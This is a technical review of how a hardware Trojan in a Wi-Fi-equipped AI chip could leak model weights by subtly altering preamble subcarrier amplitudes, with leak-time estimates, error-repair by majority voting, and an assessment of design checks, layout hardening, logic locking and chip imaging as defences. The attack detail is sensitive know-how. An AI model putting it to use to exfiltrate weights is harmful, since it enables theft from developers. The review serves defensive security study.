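# Defences against model weight theft by hardware Trojans and radio emissions

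## How a compromised chip can leak model weights by radio

A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine what it computes. Most of what a developer spends on data, computing and training time goes into producing them. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and knows the network's architecture can run the model without paying those costs.

An attacker can steal a model's weights by altering the chip that will run it, during the chip's design or manufacture. The altered chip reads the weights out of its own memory and hides them, a few bits at a time, in the radio signals the device already sends. A nearby receiver collects the bits and rebuilds the model. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the radio part of this attack on laboratory hardware, with models small enough to run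 on cameras, sensors and household devices. The paper describes this as the first use of a hidden radio channel to take an AI model from such a device.

### The chip and the people who can alter it

An accelerator is a chip, or part of one, built to run neural networks quickly. It usually has many arithmetic units working in parallel, a limited amount of on-chip memory, and a larger memory on separate chips for whatever does not fit (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, 2025). Manufacturers now sell accelerators and radios together. Synaptics (2026) announced a single chip, the SYN765x, that combines AI computing with Wi-Fi 7 for appliances and industrial equipment, and NXP offers a processor with a neural accelerator and a Wi-Fi 6 radio in one package. Nothing suggests that either product is compromised, but this section concerns devices like these, which hold model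 weights close to an antenna.

Most companies that design chips do not make them. A first-rate factory costs too much (Díaz Rizo, *Security and Trust for Wireless Integrated Circuits*, 2023), so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. They often outsource assembly and testing too, and buy ready-made blocks of circuitry from other suppliers. Any of these parties could add a hardware Trojan, a malicious change made to a chip during its design or manufacture. Suppliers of chip-design software and rogue employees could also add one (Abdelazim, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, *AI-Enabled Covert Channel Detection in RF Receiver Architectures*, 2026).

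Lee and colleagues mention Trojans that leak data, corrupt a network's outputs or drain a battery. Many Trojans stay dormant until a rare event triggers them, which helps them pass routine tests after manufacture. The Trojan used in the weight theft has no trigger and runs continuously, sending the weights from beginning to end and then starting again.

In Barbaza and colleagues' scenario, the attacker is the company that designs the device, the foundry that makes it, or an outsider who pays one of them. The victim is whoever loads a model onto the finished product. The victim has no design files to inspect and no trustworthy copy of the chip to compare it with. A chip designer who distrusts only the foundry can use several defences that are useless to the buyer of a device. The attack can work even if the victim loads the model long after the chip has left the factory, because the Trojan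 copies whatever is in the weight memory without interpreting it.

The scenario makes the substantial assumption that the attacker already knows the network's architecture (the number, types and sizes of its layers and how they connect) and lacks only the weights. Without the architecture, the attacker could not tell where each layer begins in the stolen bytes. The assumption is reasonable for many products, since developers often train a published design on their own data, and three of the networks in the tests (LeNet-5, MobileNetV3-Large and YOLO11n) are published designs. For a secret design, the attacker would need another way to learn the architecture, such as the side-channel attack described by NC State, which recovered the layer settings of networks running on a commercial Google accelerator.

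### Covert channels and side channels

A side channel is an unintended physical trace of computation. The current a chip draws depends slightly on the numbers it is processing, so an attacker who measures the current precisely enough can learn something about those numbers. *Side-Channel Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions as side channels.

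A covert channel is a path deliberately built to carry data inside a signal that appears normal. NIST's *covert channel* defines it as a channel that two cooperating entities use to pass information in violation of a system's security policy. In weight theft, those entities are the Trojan and the eavesdropper, which is the attacker's receiver. The intended receiver is the device's legitimate partner, such as a home router, and it takes no part in the covert channel.

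A side-channel attacker has to infer the weights from noisy measurements, while a Trojan transmits the bits themselves. The attacker that Barbaza and colleagues describe only has to be within radio range. Lee and colleagues review side-channel attacks that also run remotely, through power-monitoring software or a circuit that shares a rented chip with the victim, so Barbaza and colleagues overstate the difference a little when they say that side-channel attackers need the device in their hands. The two threats still call for different protection. Smoothing out a chip's power consumption, for example, does not stop a Trojan from sending weights through the antenna as part of a normal transmission.

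### Where the weights hide in a Wi-Fi frame

Wi-Fi devices transmit data in units called frames. Each frame starts with a preamble, a fixed pattern that lets a receiver synchronise. The preamble is followed by control information, which gives the data rate and length, and then by the payload, which is the data being sent. MathWorks' *Non-HT PPDU Structure*, a technical guide based on the 2020 Wi-Fi standard, divides the preamble into two training fields of 8 microseconds each. Receivers use the short training field to detect the start of a frame, set their amplification and roughly correct the frequency. They use the long training field to make finer corrections and to measure how the path through the air has altered the signal, which is called channel estimation.

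Wi-Fi sends its signal in parallel over many narrow frequencies called subcarriers. The short training field uses only 12 of the 52 subcarriers in a standard channel, and the Wi-Fi standard fixes the amplitude of each one. The Trojan hides one bit in each of eight of these subcarriers by lowering the amplitude by 15% for one value of the bit and leaving it unchanged for the other. Each frame therefore carries one byte of the model. The other four subcarriers always keep their normal amplitude, and the eavesdropper reads the hidden bits by comparing each of the eight with the average of these four.

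A 15% reduction in amplitude is about 1.4 decibels, which is not tiny. The intended receiver does not detect it because it uses the short training field only to find the frame and make rough adjustments, then discards it. The receiver estimates the channel from the long training field, which the Trojan does not change, so the payload decodes as usual. Barbaza and colleagues checked this by measuring the intended receiver's bit error rate (BER), the fraction of received bits that are wrong. With reductions of up to 15%, the BER was the same with and without the Trojan. With reductions of 20% or more, the BER was higher, and a user might begin to notice a poorer connection. A larger reduction makes the hidden bits easier for the eavesdropper to read, so the researchers chose 15%, the largest setting they found to be free of side effects.

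(In one place they print the figure as 0.15%, but their measurements and their choice of setting all use 15%. They also describe the bit rule in opposite senses for the transmitter and the receiver. Neither slip affects the results.)

*Leaking Wireless ICs via Hardware Trojan-Infected Synchronization* (Díaz-Rizo, Aboushady and Stratigopoulos, 2023) described the covert channel as a way to leak secrets such as encryption keys, before it was used to steal AI model weights. A later review by Abdelazim and colleagues concludes that, for reductions below 15%, the channel evades every known defence except neural-network detectors. The weight theft is at the edge of that range. The channel, the weight theft and the review all come from the same laboratory at Sorbonne Université in Paris, so the review is not an independent assessment of the channel's stealth.

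Ordinary Wi-Fi encryption doesn't prevent this leak because it scrambles only the contents of the payload. The preamble belongs to the physical layer, the part of the radio that turns bits into a waveform. Newer versions of Wi-Fi still have this hiding place. According to MathWorks' *UHR PPDU Structure*, frames in Wi-Fi 6, Wi-Fi 7 and the draft of Wi-Fi 8 open with the same training fields so that older equipment can recognise them. Barbaza and colleagues worked with the older frame format. They argue, without a demonstration, that the attack extends to Bluetooth and ZigBee because those systems also synchronise on a preamble.

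### How long the leak takes

The number of frames needed follows from the size of the model:

$$\text{frames needed} = \frac{\text{number of weights} \times \text{bits per weight}}{8 \times \text{bytes leaked per frame}}$$

MobileNetV3-Large, an image classifier designed for mobile devices, has about 5.48 million 32-bit weights. Leaking them at one byte per frame would take about 21.9 million frames. The channel was first designed to leak secrets such as encryption keys, and a 128-bit key would take 16 frames.

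Barbaza and colleagues calculated the leak rate by adding up the time needed to send one frame at 54 megabits per second. The device waits 28 microseconds to be sure the channel is free, then spends 20 microseconds on the preamble and control information and about 224 on a full payload of 1,500 bytes. After a pause of 10 microseconds, the intended receiver takes 40 to acknowledge the frame. Each frame leaks one byte, so the total of 322 microseconds gives a rate of about 3,105 bytes per second. All the published leak times use this rate, which comes from the protocol's timings rather than a measurement. At that rate, a copy of MobileNetV3-Large takes 1 hour 58 minutes to leak. A version of LeNet-5, a very small network that reads handwritten digits, takes 20 seconds after quantization, which reduces the precision of a model's numbers, for example from 32 bits to 8 (Smith and Ingram, 2025,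 *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*).

This rate assumes that the device sends 3,105 full frames every second, a continuous upload of about 37 megabits per second that few household gadgets sustain. A camera streaming video at 4 megabits per second in full frames would need about 18 hours to leak MobileNetV3-Large, and a sensor that sends one frame per second would need more than eight months. The leak's speed depends on the number of frames, not the amount of data in them, so a device that sends many short frames leaks faster than one that sends the same data in long ones. If the device stops transmitting, the leak pauses and then resumes when transmission does.

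### Reception errors and how the attacker repairs them

How well the eavesdropper can read the hidden bits depends on its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the received signal power relative to noise. SNR is usually given in decibels (dB). The signal has 100 times the power of the noise at 20 dB and 1,000 times at 30 dB. Barbaza and colleagues treat 20 dB as the minimum for reliable high-speed Wi-Fi.

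In tests on real radio hardware, the eavesdropper's bit error rate (BER) at 30 dB with the 15% setting was below 10⁻⁸, or fewer than two wrong bits among the 175 million in MobileNetV3-Large. All the test models kept their original accuracy after a single copy. At 20 dB the BER was about 7 × 10⁻⁴, at which MobileNetV3-Large would arrive with about 123,000 wrong bits, and every model except the quantized LeNet-5 lost accuracy sharply.

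Some of the models lost accuracy after very few bit errors. The accuracy of MobileNetV3-Large began to fall at error rates below 10⁻⁷, or fewer than 18 wrong bits in the whole model. Part of each 32-bit floating-point number is an exponent, which sets its scale, and one wrong bit there can turn a small weight into an enormous one. The 8-bit integers of a quantized model have no exponent, and the quantized LeNet-5 tolerated error rates above 10⁻³. Quantizing a model so that it fits on a small device therefore has a drawback, because it also makes the model quicker to steal and, judging by this one small network, easier to steal through noise.

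The attacker's remedy is patience. Since the Trojan sends the weights in a loop, the eavesdropper can record several copies and, for each bit, keep the value that appears most often. A majority vote goes wrong only when more than half of the copies are wrong. If each received bit has a probability *f* of being wrong, and the errors in different copies are independent, then the error rate after a vote among *N* copies (*N* being odd) is

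$$p = \sum_{n=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{n} f^{n} (1-f)^{N-n}$$

a standard result that appears in MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. With *f* at 7 × 10⁻⁴, three copies bring the error rate down to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, and five bring it to about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹.

Barbaza and colleagues report that three copies brought the error rate below 10⁻⁵, enough to restore the 32-bit LeNet-5, and that nine brought it below 10⁻⁸, enough for every model they tried. By the formula, five copies should have been enough to reach the lower rate, a difference they do not discuss. One possible explanation is that real errors are not independent. If a particular subcarrier reaches the eavesdropper weakly, the same bits may come out wrong in many of the copies, which makes voting less effective. Sending nine copies also takes nine times as long, which raises the time for MobileNetV3-Large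 from two hours to nearly 18.

Voting also deals only with flipped bits. If the eavesdropper misses a frame, the continuous stream loses a byte and every byte after it shifts. Some losses seem inevitable across 22 million frames, but Barbaza and colleagues do not describe how their receiver would notice the gaps or line up the copies.

### From small models to large ones

The leak time is proportional to the model's size. The table gives the published times for leaking one copy of each of the five test models, and estimates times for two larger models at the same rate of 3,105 bytes per second. The last column multiplies these times by nine, for an eavesdropper at 20 dB.

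| Model | Size of weights | One copy | Nine copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, quantized to 8 bits | 61 kB | 20 seconds | 3 minutes |
| LeNet-5, 32 bits | 247 kB | 79 seconds | 12 minutes |
| YOLO11n (object detection) | 10.5 MB | 56 minutes | 8.4 hours |
| Spiking network (gesture recognition) | 17.0 MB | 1 h 31 min | 13.7 hours |
| MobileNetV3-Large (image classification) | 21.9 MB | 1 h 58 min | 17.7 hours |
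| 7 billion weights at 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 13 days | 117 days |
| 1 trillion weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 10 years | 92 years |

Leaking a language model with 7 billion weights, which can run on a good laptop or phone, would take 13 days. That is short enough to be worrying, but the chip would have to transmit at full speed without interruption, with over 5 terabytes of ordinary traffic to carry the hidden bytes. Another difficulty is that the Trojan takes weights from on-chip memory, which holds far less than the model's 3.5 GB. Most of the model would sit in separate memory chips and pass through the accelerator in pieces, so the Trojan would have to catch each piece and keep track of the order. Barbaza and colleagues did not attempt this.

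This channel is impractical for stealing a model with a trillion weights. The leak would take ten years, which is longer than any such model is likely to stay in use, and models of that size normally run in data centres, on accelerators that have no Wi-Fi radio. The realistic targets are small, specialised models on connected devices.

### What the prototype left out

The prototype consisted of two programmable radio boards, one acting as the compromised device and the other as the eavesdropper. The first board's programmable chip had no room for an accelerator, so Barbaza and colleagues supplied the weights from outside. They argue that this makes no difference, since the Trojan needs only a connection to the memory where the weights are. That seems right for the radio channel, but the first step of the theft is still supported only by argument, because the prototype did not test whether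 a hidden circuit can read weights from a working accelerator and carry them across the chip to the radio.

The evidence on the Trojan's size has the same gap. Adding the Trojan raised the logic used by the radio's physical layer by 1%, from 35,751 units to 36,104, and had no appreciable effect on power consumption. The number of registers fell slightly, probably because the design software happened to arrange the circuit differently. These figures cover only the radio part of the Trojan and leave out the connection to an accelerator's memory, which would have to cross from one part of the chip to another and might be the easiest piece to find. They also come from a programmable chip, which a designer can reconfigure at will, whereas a foundry would have to fit the circuit into somebody else's finished layout.

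Barbaza and colleagues give the eavesdropper's range as 30 to 50 metres indoors and more than 100 metres outdoors, which are typical distances for 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi. Their experiments varied the signal-to-noise ratio but included no test of the theft at a given distance or through a given number of walls.

None of this makes the attack implausible. A foundry or design house with bad intentions has far more resources than a university laboratory, and the radio channel, the most unusual part of the scheme, worked. The theft still needs four things at once, and a defence can deny any of them:

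- A Trojan that goes unnoticed, both in the design files and in the finished chip.
- Weights that the Trojan can read in usable form from the device's memory.
- Enough altered transmissions to carry the whole model, with the alterations intact: about 22 million frames for one copy of MobileNetV3-Large.
- An eavesdropper with adequate SNR, which in the laboratory meant 30 dB for a clean single copy, or 20 dB and the time to collect nine.

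## Checking a chip design before manufacture

Before a chip is manufactured, its design is a set of files. Engineers first describe what the chip should do in code, at the register-transfer level. Software turns that code into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the wires between them, and then into a layout, the geometric plan that the foundry works from. A Trojan added at any of these stages is in the files, so anyone who has them can look for it.

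The company that owns a chip design can normally check it before manufacture for Trojans added by its own employees or suppliers. The buyer of a finished device can't run these checks because it has no design files. Abdelazim and colleagues list the main checks and note that researchers have not yet tried these general methods on Trojans in a radio's physical layer. The results below come from processors, encryption circuits and benchmark designs, so the checks' value against weight theft can only be inferred.

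### Following the weights through the circuit

Information flow tracking checks whether secret data can influence a part of the chip that should be independent of it. An engineer names a source, here the weight memory, and a sink, here the preamble generator. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, state the goal as a formula. If *s* stands for the secret inputs, *p* for all the other inputs and *f* for the value at the sink, then

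$$f(p, s) = f(p, s') \quad \text{for all } p, s, s'$$

Changing the weights, in other words, must never change the preamble.

Nobody can try every pair of weights, so the tool gives each signal a one-bit label that means "may depend on the secret". The label starts on for the weight memory and off for every other input. Each gate gets an extra rule that works out the label of its output, so the labels spread through the simulated circuit along with the data. If a label that is on reaches the sink, the tool raises an alarm. The extra logic exists only in the simulation, so it takes up no space on the chip.

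Take an AND gate, whose output *y* is 1 only when its inputs *a* and *b* are both 1. Writing *aᵗ* for the label of *a*, and reading the dot as "and" and the plus sign as "or", the exact rule is

$$y^t = a^t \cdot b^t + a^t \cdot b + a \cdot b^t$$

Suppose the inputs to an AND gate are *a*, one bit of a weight, and *b*, an ordinary control bit. When *b* is 0, the output is 0 whatever the weight bit is, so it stays unlabelled. When *b* is 1, the output copies the weight bit and gets its label. A cruder rule would label the output whenever either input has a label. That rule takes less computation to simulate, but it raises an alarm even when *b* is 0.

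The other important part is a selector, which passes on *a* when a signal *s* is 0 and *b* when *s* is 1. Its output gets the label if the chosen input has one. It also gets the label if *s* has one and the choice could make a difference, because *a* and *b* differ or one of them is labelled. Here is how that rule works on three simplified circuits:

| Circuit | Signal that selects | Values to choose from | Label on the output |
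|---|---|---|---|
| Clean preamble generator | None | Normal amplitude only | Off |
| Generator with the Trojan | A bit of a weight | Normal amplitude, or 15% less | On, a correct alarm |
| Clean camera that transmits only when its model sees a person | The model's decision | Silence, or the normal preamble | On, a false alarm |

The secret determines which amplitude the Trojan uses, but neither amplitude is itself secret, so a tool that follows only copied data would miss the leak. *Qihe* (2026) describes a tool that traces labels through the design code without simulating it. On Trust-Hub, a widely used public collection of Trojan-infected designs, the tool missed four cases, all of which leaked secrets through this kind of control decision.

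The camera example shows the main difficulty with the method. A model's answers depend on its weights, so every answer inherits the label, and the device may legitimately put those answers in a payload or use them to decide when to transmit. The antenna signal therefore carries the label even in a device without a Trojan, and a rule that weights must never influence the antenna would be useless. The rule has to allow the weights to affect the payload through the model's output, but not to affect the preamble.

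This is possible for the short training field, because the Wi-Fi standard fixes its values and they should not depend on any other data. The engineer can place the sink at those stored values, before the switch that starts a transmission and before the preamble and payload join into one signal. This removes the camera's false alarm but keeps the alarm for the Trojan. The permitted path is harder to check. Abdelazim and colleagues list other covert channels that hide data in the payload's signal points, in its error-correcting bits or in the timing of packets, all of which vary in normal use. An engineer who removes the label from the model's output also removes it from anything a Trojan has hidden there.

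Even exact rules can also raise false alarms, because they ignore the connections between signals. An AND gate that combines a secret bit with its inverse always outputs 0, yet the output still gets the label. *DejaVuzz* (2025) describes a worse problem, in which labels reach the control logic, spread to more and more registers as the simulation runs, and hide the leak the engineer is looking for.

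Exact rules make the simulated design larger and slower to run. Fan and colleagues measured an existing tool that uses them, CellIFT, on six open-source processor designs. On average, it made the design 5.64 times larger and the simulation 34.65 times slower. The largest processor, with 136,000 cells (small ready-made circuits such as gates), ran 144 times slower. Their own tool starts with crude rules and refines only the ones that cause false alarms. It cut the averages to 1.42 times the size and 1.79 times the running time, with at most two false alarms per processor. They were looking for processor instructions whose timing depends on secret data, but they expect similar reductions for other leaks. They did not test a chip with an accelerator and a radio.

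Simulation also reveals only what happens while it is running. The weight-stealing Trojan runs continuously, so it would show up within a few frames. A designer could even catch it without labels, by simulating some frames with real weights in memory and comparing each preamble with the values in the standard. This comparison works only for fields with fixed contents, and it would miss the Trojan if the engineers simulated the radio on its own, because there would be no weights to leak. A Trojan that waits for a trigger is harder to catch by either method. No weight data flows until the trigger arrives, so until then the exact AND rule correctly reports no flow.

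### Bought-in blocks and proofs

Structural analysis is meant to find those dormant Trojans, especially in circuit blocks from other suppliers, for which the buyer has no golden reference. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Design for Assurance*, simulate the block and flag any cell whose output rarely changes, or whose inputs never take certain combinations. One of their test circuits leaks an encryption key when it receives one particular input out of 2¹²⁸, and part of its trigger never changed in 20,000 random tests. A formal prover then checks whether any input could change each flagged cell, which recovers the trigger. The method detected Trojans from Trust-Hub and some newer ones designed to evade testing.

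Hu and colleagues' method would probably miss the weight theft because it leaves out always-on Trojans, such as the one that steals weights, on the grounds that routine testing should expose them. Routine testing would expose this Trojan if it compared the preamble with the standard, but not if it only checked that a receiver can decode the frames, since the payload decodes as usual.

With proof-carrying hardware, the supplier delivers the block with a formal proof that the circuit meets an agreed specification. The buyer's computer checks the proof, which is much easier than finding one. For a preamble generator, the specification could require the output to match the standard's values for every possible input, whatever the weight memory contains. A proof of that would rule out a Trojan in the block, even one with a very rare trigger. But it would cover only the properties somebody thought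 to specify and only the circuit included in the proof, so it would not detect a change further along the transmitter.

There is little evidence on how well this would scale. *LLM-IFT* (2025) mentions earlier work that applied gate-level flow tracking, combined with machine-checked proofs, to a small processor and an encryption circuit. It describes gate-level tracking as impractical for large chips because of the resources required.

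### Machine learning on netlists

A netlist is a graph, with gates as nodes and wires as links, so researchers have trained neural networks to recognise the parts that look like Trojans. *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* (2026) reports that its network found 99.59% of Trojan gates and passed 99.98% of clean ones. An earlier network, GNN4Gate, found 87.14% and passed 99.73%. At its reported rate, the newer network would raise about 200 false alarms on a chip with a million clean gates, few enough for engineers to inspect by hand.

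Detectors perform much worse on less familiar designs. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) generated Trojans in netlists as large as those of commercial chips, which can have millions of wires. Representative graph-learning detectors failed to find them. *TROJAN-GUARD* (2025) argues that earlier studies covered too few kinds of design, and builds a broader dataset. A detector that does well on small circuits with familiar Trojans may have learned to recognise little beyond those Trojans.

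A 2025 contest run by the design-software company Cadence gives a better idea of how common false alarms are. Entrants received 60 unfamiliar netlists, 40 with a Trojan and 20 without. Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026), in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, report that the top five teams cleared only 70% of the clean designs. A company using such a tool would waste a lot of time investigating honest suppliers.

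Nader Tehrani and colleagues did better without machine learning. They wrote a search rule for each known type of Trojan, based on its published code, and correctly cleared 19 of the 20 clean designs. Every contest team had also got the twentieth wrong. Their program checked all 60 netlists in under a minute on a desktop computer. The language model they trained for comparison needed hours of training and was much worse at identifying the Trojan's gates.

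Their success depended on knowing what to look for. The contest had ten types of Trojan. The rule they describe for detecting leaks of secret data searches for a chain of storage cells that generates a pseudo-random stream and mixes it with a key. The weight-stealing Trojan doesn't need such a chain. Somebody could write a rule for it, perhaps one that looks for any connection between the weight memory and the preamble generator, but that would be a simple form of flow tracking.

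### Leaving the foundry no room

All these methods check the design files before the foundry receives the layout, so they cannot detect a Trojan that the foundry adds later. To find one, the design company would have to examine the finished chips, for instance by imaging them. Before manufacture, it can make the layout difficult to alter.

A chip layout is a grid of sites, some of them empty, and a foundry needs empty sites for a Trojan's gates and free tracks for its wires. Designers can fill the gaps with tamper-evident cells, which the foundry can't remove unnoticed. However, *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) explains that filling every gap this way leaves too little room for the wiring, so designers concentrate on the area around sensitive circuits. Trippel and colleagues examined more than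 60 layouts of three designs. Some defences were ineffective, and the better ones still left tens to thousands of ways to insert a particular Trojan.

*A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* (Eslami, Johara and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that closes the gaps instead of filling them. It shifts existing cells sideways, or occasionally up or down a row, until no run of 20 or more adjoining empty sites remains. The method eliminated every such gap in 12 test circuits at the 45 nm generation of chip technology, and a combined score for power, speed, area and wiring got worse by 0.13% on average. Earlier methods had larger overheads, mostly because they added cells. The paper cites increases in total power of 2% to 14% for one of them and up to 18% for another.

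They did not try to insert a Trojan into the hardened layouts, and a layout without large gaps is not necessarily safe. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this, from a contest at the more modern 7 nm generation. Four teams, of 23 designers in total, hardened the layouts of six encryption circuits. Three specialists then tried to insert 36 different Trojans, some of which leaked secrets. The organisers banned filler cells because an attacker can remove them without affecting the chip's function.

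The defenders made insertion harder but never prevented it. With their most aggressive method, the attackers fitted every Trojan into every hardened layout, though most of the results broke manufacturing or timing rules and would have needed repair. The winning team removed every large gap (by the same 20-site definition) from one circuit, but the attackers still inserted a Trojan that leaked data without breaking any manufacturing rule. The attackers made room by rearranging the existing circuit, which Trippel and colleagues had considered extremely challenging.

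After the contest, the attackers improved their methods and tried again on the layouts of the top three teams. This time 18 of 108 attempts succeeded automatically without a violation, compared with one before. Knechtel and colleagues estimate that about 84% could have succeeded if the attackers had also made repairs by hand. Each automated attempt took only tens of minutes.

The defence took an estimated 3,240 hours of work, nearly two years for one full-time engineer, and about half of the 497 submitted layouts broke at least one rule. Power consumption hardly changed and most of the layouts shrank, but the organisers had deliberately left the original layouts unoptimised, so these results understate the power and area the defences would need on a well-optimised design.

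Nobody manufactured these chips, and the contest did not test whether the Trojans would have escaped detection after manufacture. Stealing weights also requires a connection from the accelerator's memory to the radio, which may be harder to fit than a Trojan next to an encryption circuit. Hardening should make inserting a Trojan slower and riskier for a foundry, but the contest gives no reason to think it would stop a determined foundry.

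### Locking the radio with a key

Logic locking adds gates that make a circuit malfunction unless it receives a secret key. The design company loads the key after manufacture, so the foundry never has it. Some defences, such as *TroLLoc* (2024), combine logic locking with layout hardening. For radios, *SyncLock* (2022) proposed locking the preamble. Díaz Rizo, Aboushady and Stratigopoulos, who wrote it, published the covert channel later used in the weight theft in 2023.

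SyncLock builds a fixed error into the end of the transmitter's digital circuitry, where it corrupts the short training field of every frame. Earlier in the circuit, the key applies a corruption of its own. Both use XOR, an operation that flips a bit wherever the key has a 1:

$$\text{output} = (\text{preamble} \oplus \text{key}) \oplus \text{built-in error}$$

If the key equals the built-in error, the two cancel. Suppose the preamble is 1011 and the error is 0110. The key 0110 turns the preamble into 1101, and the error turns it back into 1011. With the wrong key 0101, the result is 1000. In the real circuit, a wrong key means the receiver cannot find the start of the frame.

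The full key has 512 bits, and an error in any one of 192 of them blocks communication. On a programmable radio board, the correct key left the bit error rate unchanged, while a wrong key made communication impossible. The lock added 1.1152% to the area of the radio's digital circuitry and had no noticeable effect on power. Díaz Rizo and colleagues leave out the tamper-proof memory that holds the key. Eslami and colleagues, discussing locking in general, warn that such memory is hard to obtain and adds significant cost.

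SyncLock is meant to stop piracy, such as a foundry selling extra chips on the side. Abdelazim and colleagues also count locking among the defences against covert channels, because a foundry that can't understand a circuit will struggle to add to it. SyncLock seems a weak protection against weight theft, though, because the correct preamble is in a public standard and a chip in a customer's hands already has its key. With the key in place, the XOR operations cancel each other whatever preamble goes in, so a Trojan's changes to the preamble remain in the output. Díaz Rizo and colleagues did not test the lock against a Trojan. Scrambling the preamble so that only the intended receiver can use it is a different technique, which is part of encrypting the frames.

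Locking does not help if the designer is the attacker, as is possible in Barbaza and colleagues' scenario, because the designer chooses the key, knows the built-in error and activates the chips. Layout hardening also fails against a malicious designer, who can insert the Trojan first and then close the gaps around it.

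## Inspecting and testing finished chips

To find a Trojan that the foundry added, a design company can compare the returned chips against its layout file. The file serves as a golden reference, meaning a chip or design file known to be free of Trojans. Buyers of finished devices have no golden reference, so they cannot use most of the methods below.

The theft first requires a Trojan that goes unnoticed, and these methods try to detect it. Tests of the methods used other Trojans, or stand-ins for Trojans, so their value against weight theft is an inference.

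### Comparing every cell with the layout

The most thorough check is to photograph the chip's circuitry and compare it with the plan. Puschner, Moos and colleagues did this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) for four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm generations of chip technology (smaller numbers mean smaller features). One team made ten changes per chip, and the other had to find them.

The first team could not alter the finished chips, so it altered their layout files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains. When the team replaced a working gate in the file with an empty filler cell, the chip appeared to have an added gate. For each chip, the team made four of these changes and six in which it swapped one gate for another. In total, it made 40 changes among 3.4 million cells.

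The cells lie at the bottom of a chip, under the layers of wiring, so the second team worked from the back. They milled and etched away the silicon to expose the cells, then took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope. This process destroyed the chip. Software stitched the pictures together and lined them up with the layout file, correcting for a slight distortion from the stitching. It then cut out the image of each cell.

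To find added cells, the software looked for bright dots in filler positions. These dots are vias, small vertical metal connections that working cells contain and filler cells should not, so any dots there suggested an added cell. To find replaced cells, the software compared each cell with a reference image of the type named in the layout, and flagged it if the two differed too much.

| Technology | Cells | Area imaged | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
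|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. About one in every 6,600 cells raised a false alarm, few enough for a person to check. Dirt contributed to the errors, since a single hair or speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. The researchers at Ruhr University Bochum expect better results from a clean room.

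The inspection found all 16 of the cells that had been added singly, which is encouraging for a design company worried about weight theft, because a foundry would probably have to add many cells to build the weight-stealing Trojan. The Trojan in Barbaza and colleagues' prototype added 353 units of logic to the radio alone, though units on a programmable chip don't translate directly into cells. The images don't show the wiring above the cells, so they would miss a Trojan made only of rerouted wires, but the weight-stealing Trojan also needs logic.

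However, comparing a chip with its layout file won't reveal a Trojan that a malicious designer put in the file, because the chip will match the file.

### Cells that look the same

Puschner and colleagues suspected that sharper images or better software would have caught the three missed cells. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They compared cells by the positions of their vias, using 50 examples of each type to remove noise. Their similarity score is the share of vias that line up, so 12 matches out of 16 give a score of 0.75.

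The new software method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first study missed, and cut the false alarms for replaced cells at 28 nm from 343 to 91. But at 65 nm it raised false alarms from 6 to over 5,000, because it misclassified bright specks in the images as vias.

But Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that do different things and have identical via patterns. The 28 nm cell library had five such pairs, the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each, and the 65 nm library had some pairs with nearly identical patterns. Most of the pairs are logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a bit on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. The average similarity between cells was also higher at 28 nm (0.5) than in the older generations (0.35 to 0.37). Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as chips shrink further.

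To show that this matters, they put a backdoor into the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor, by swapping cells for their look-alikes. The backdoor gives every program the highest level of access. Two swaps were enough at 28 nm and three at 65 nm, and no wires had to move. They checked the designs in simulation but did not manufacture them.

Swaps like these seem a poor way to build the weight-stealing Trojan, because flipping the output of an existing gate doesn't create a path from the weight memory to the antenna. But it could disable a protection, such as a check that keeps other parts of the chip out of that memory.

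Designers can avoid the problem with little effect on the chip. Dorschel and colleagues redesigned the 28 nm processor without the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. Its area grew by 0.013%, its power by 0.022% and its delays by 0.047%. The foundry still has the nine cell types, but any cell it swapped in would now look different from the one it replaced. Any company that plans to inspect its chips should probably design them this way.

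Instead of swapping cells, a foundry could make a subtler change by altering the doping (the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves) while leaving the visible layout intact. Some microscope techniques reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and hard to apply across a whole chip. They concede that no practical defence exists against a foundry with unlimited freedom to alter the manufacturing process.

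### Time and money

The 28 nm chip took 36 hours to image and had an area of less than one square millimetre. Large AI accelerators are hundreds of times bigger. For a chip of 800 mm², which is an assumed size near the maximum that standard chip-printing equipment can expose in one piece, the same speed gives

$$\frac{36\ \text{hours}}{0.962\ \text{mm}^2} \times 800\ \text{mm}^2 \approx 29{,}900\ \text{hours} \approx 3.4\ \text{years}$$

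on one microscope running day and night. Forty microscopes could do it in a month if the inspectors divided the chip among them.

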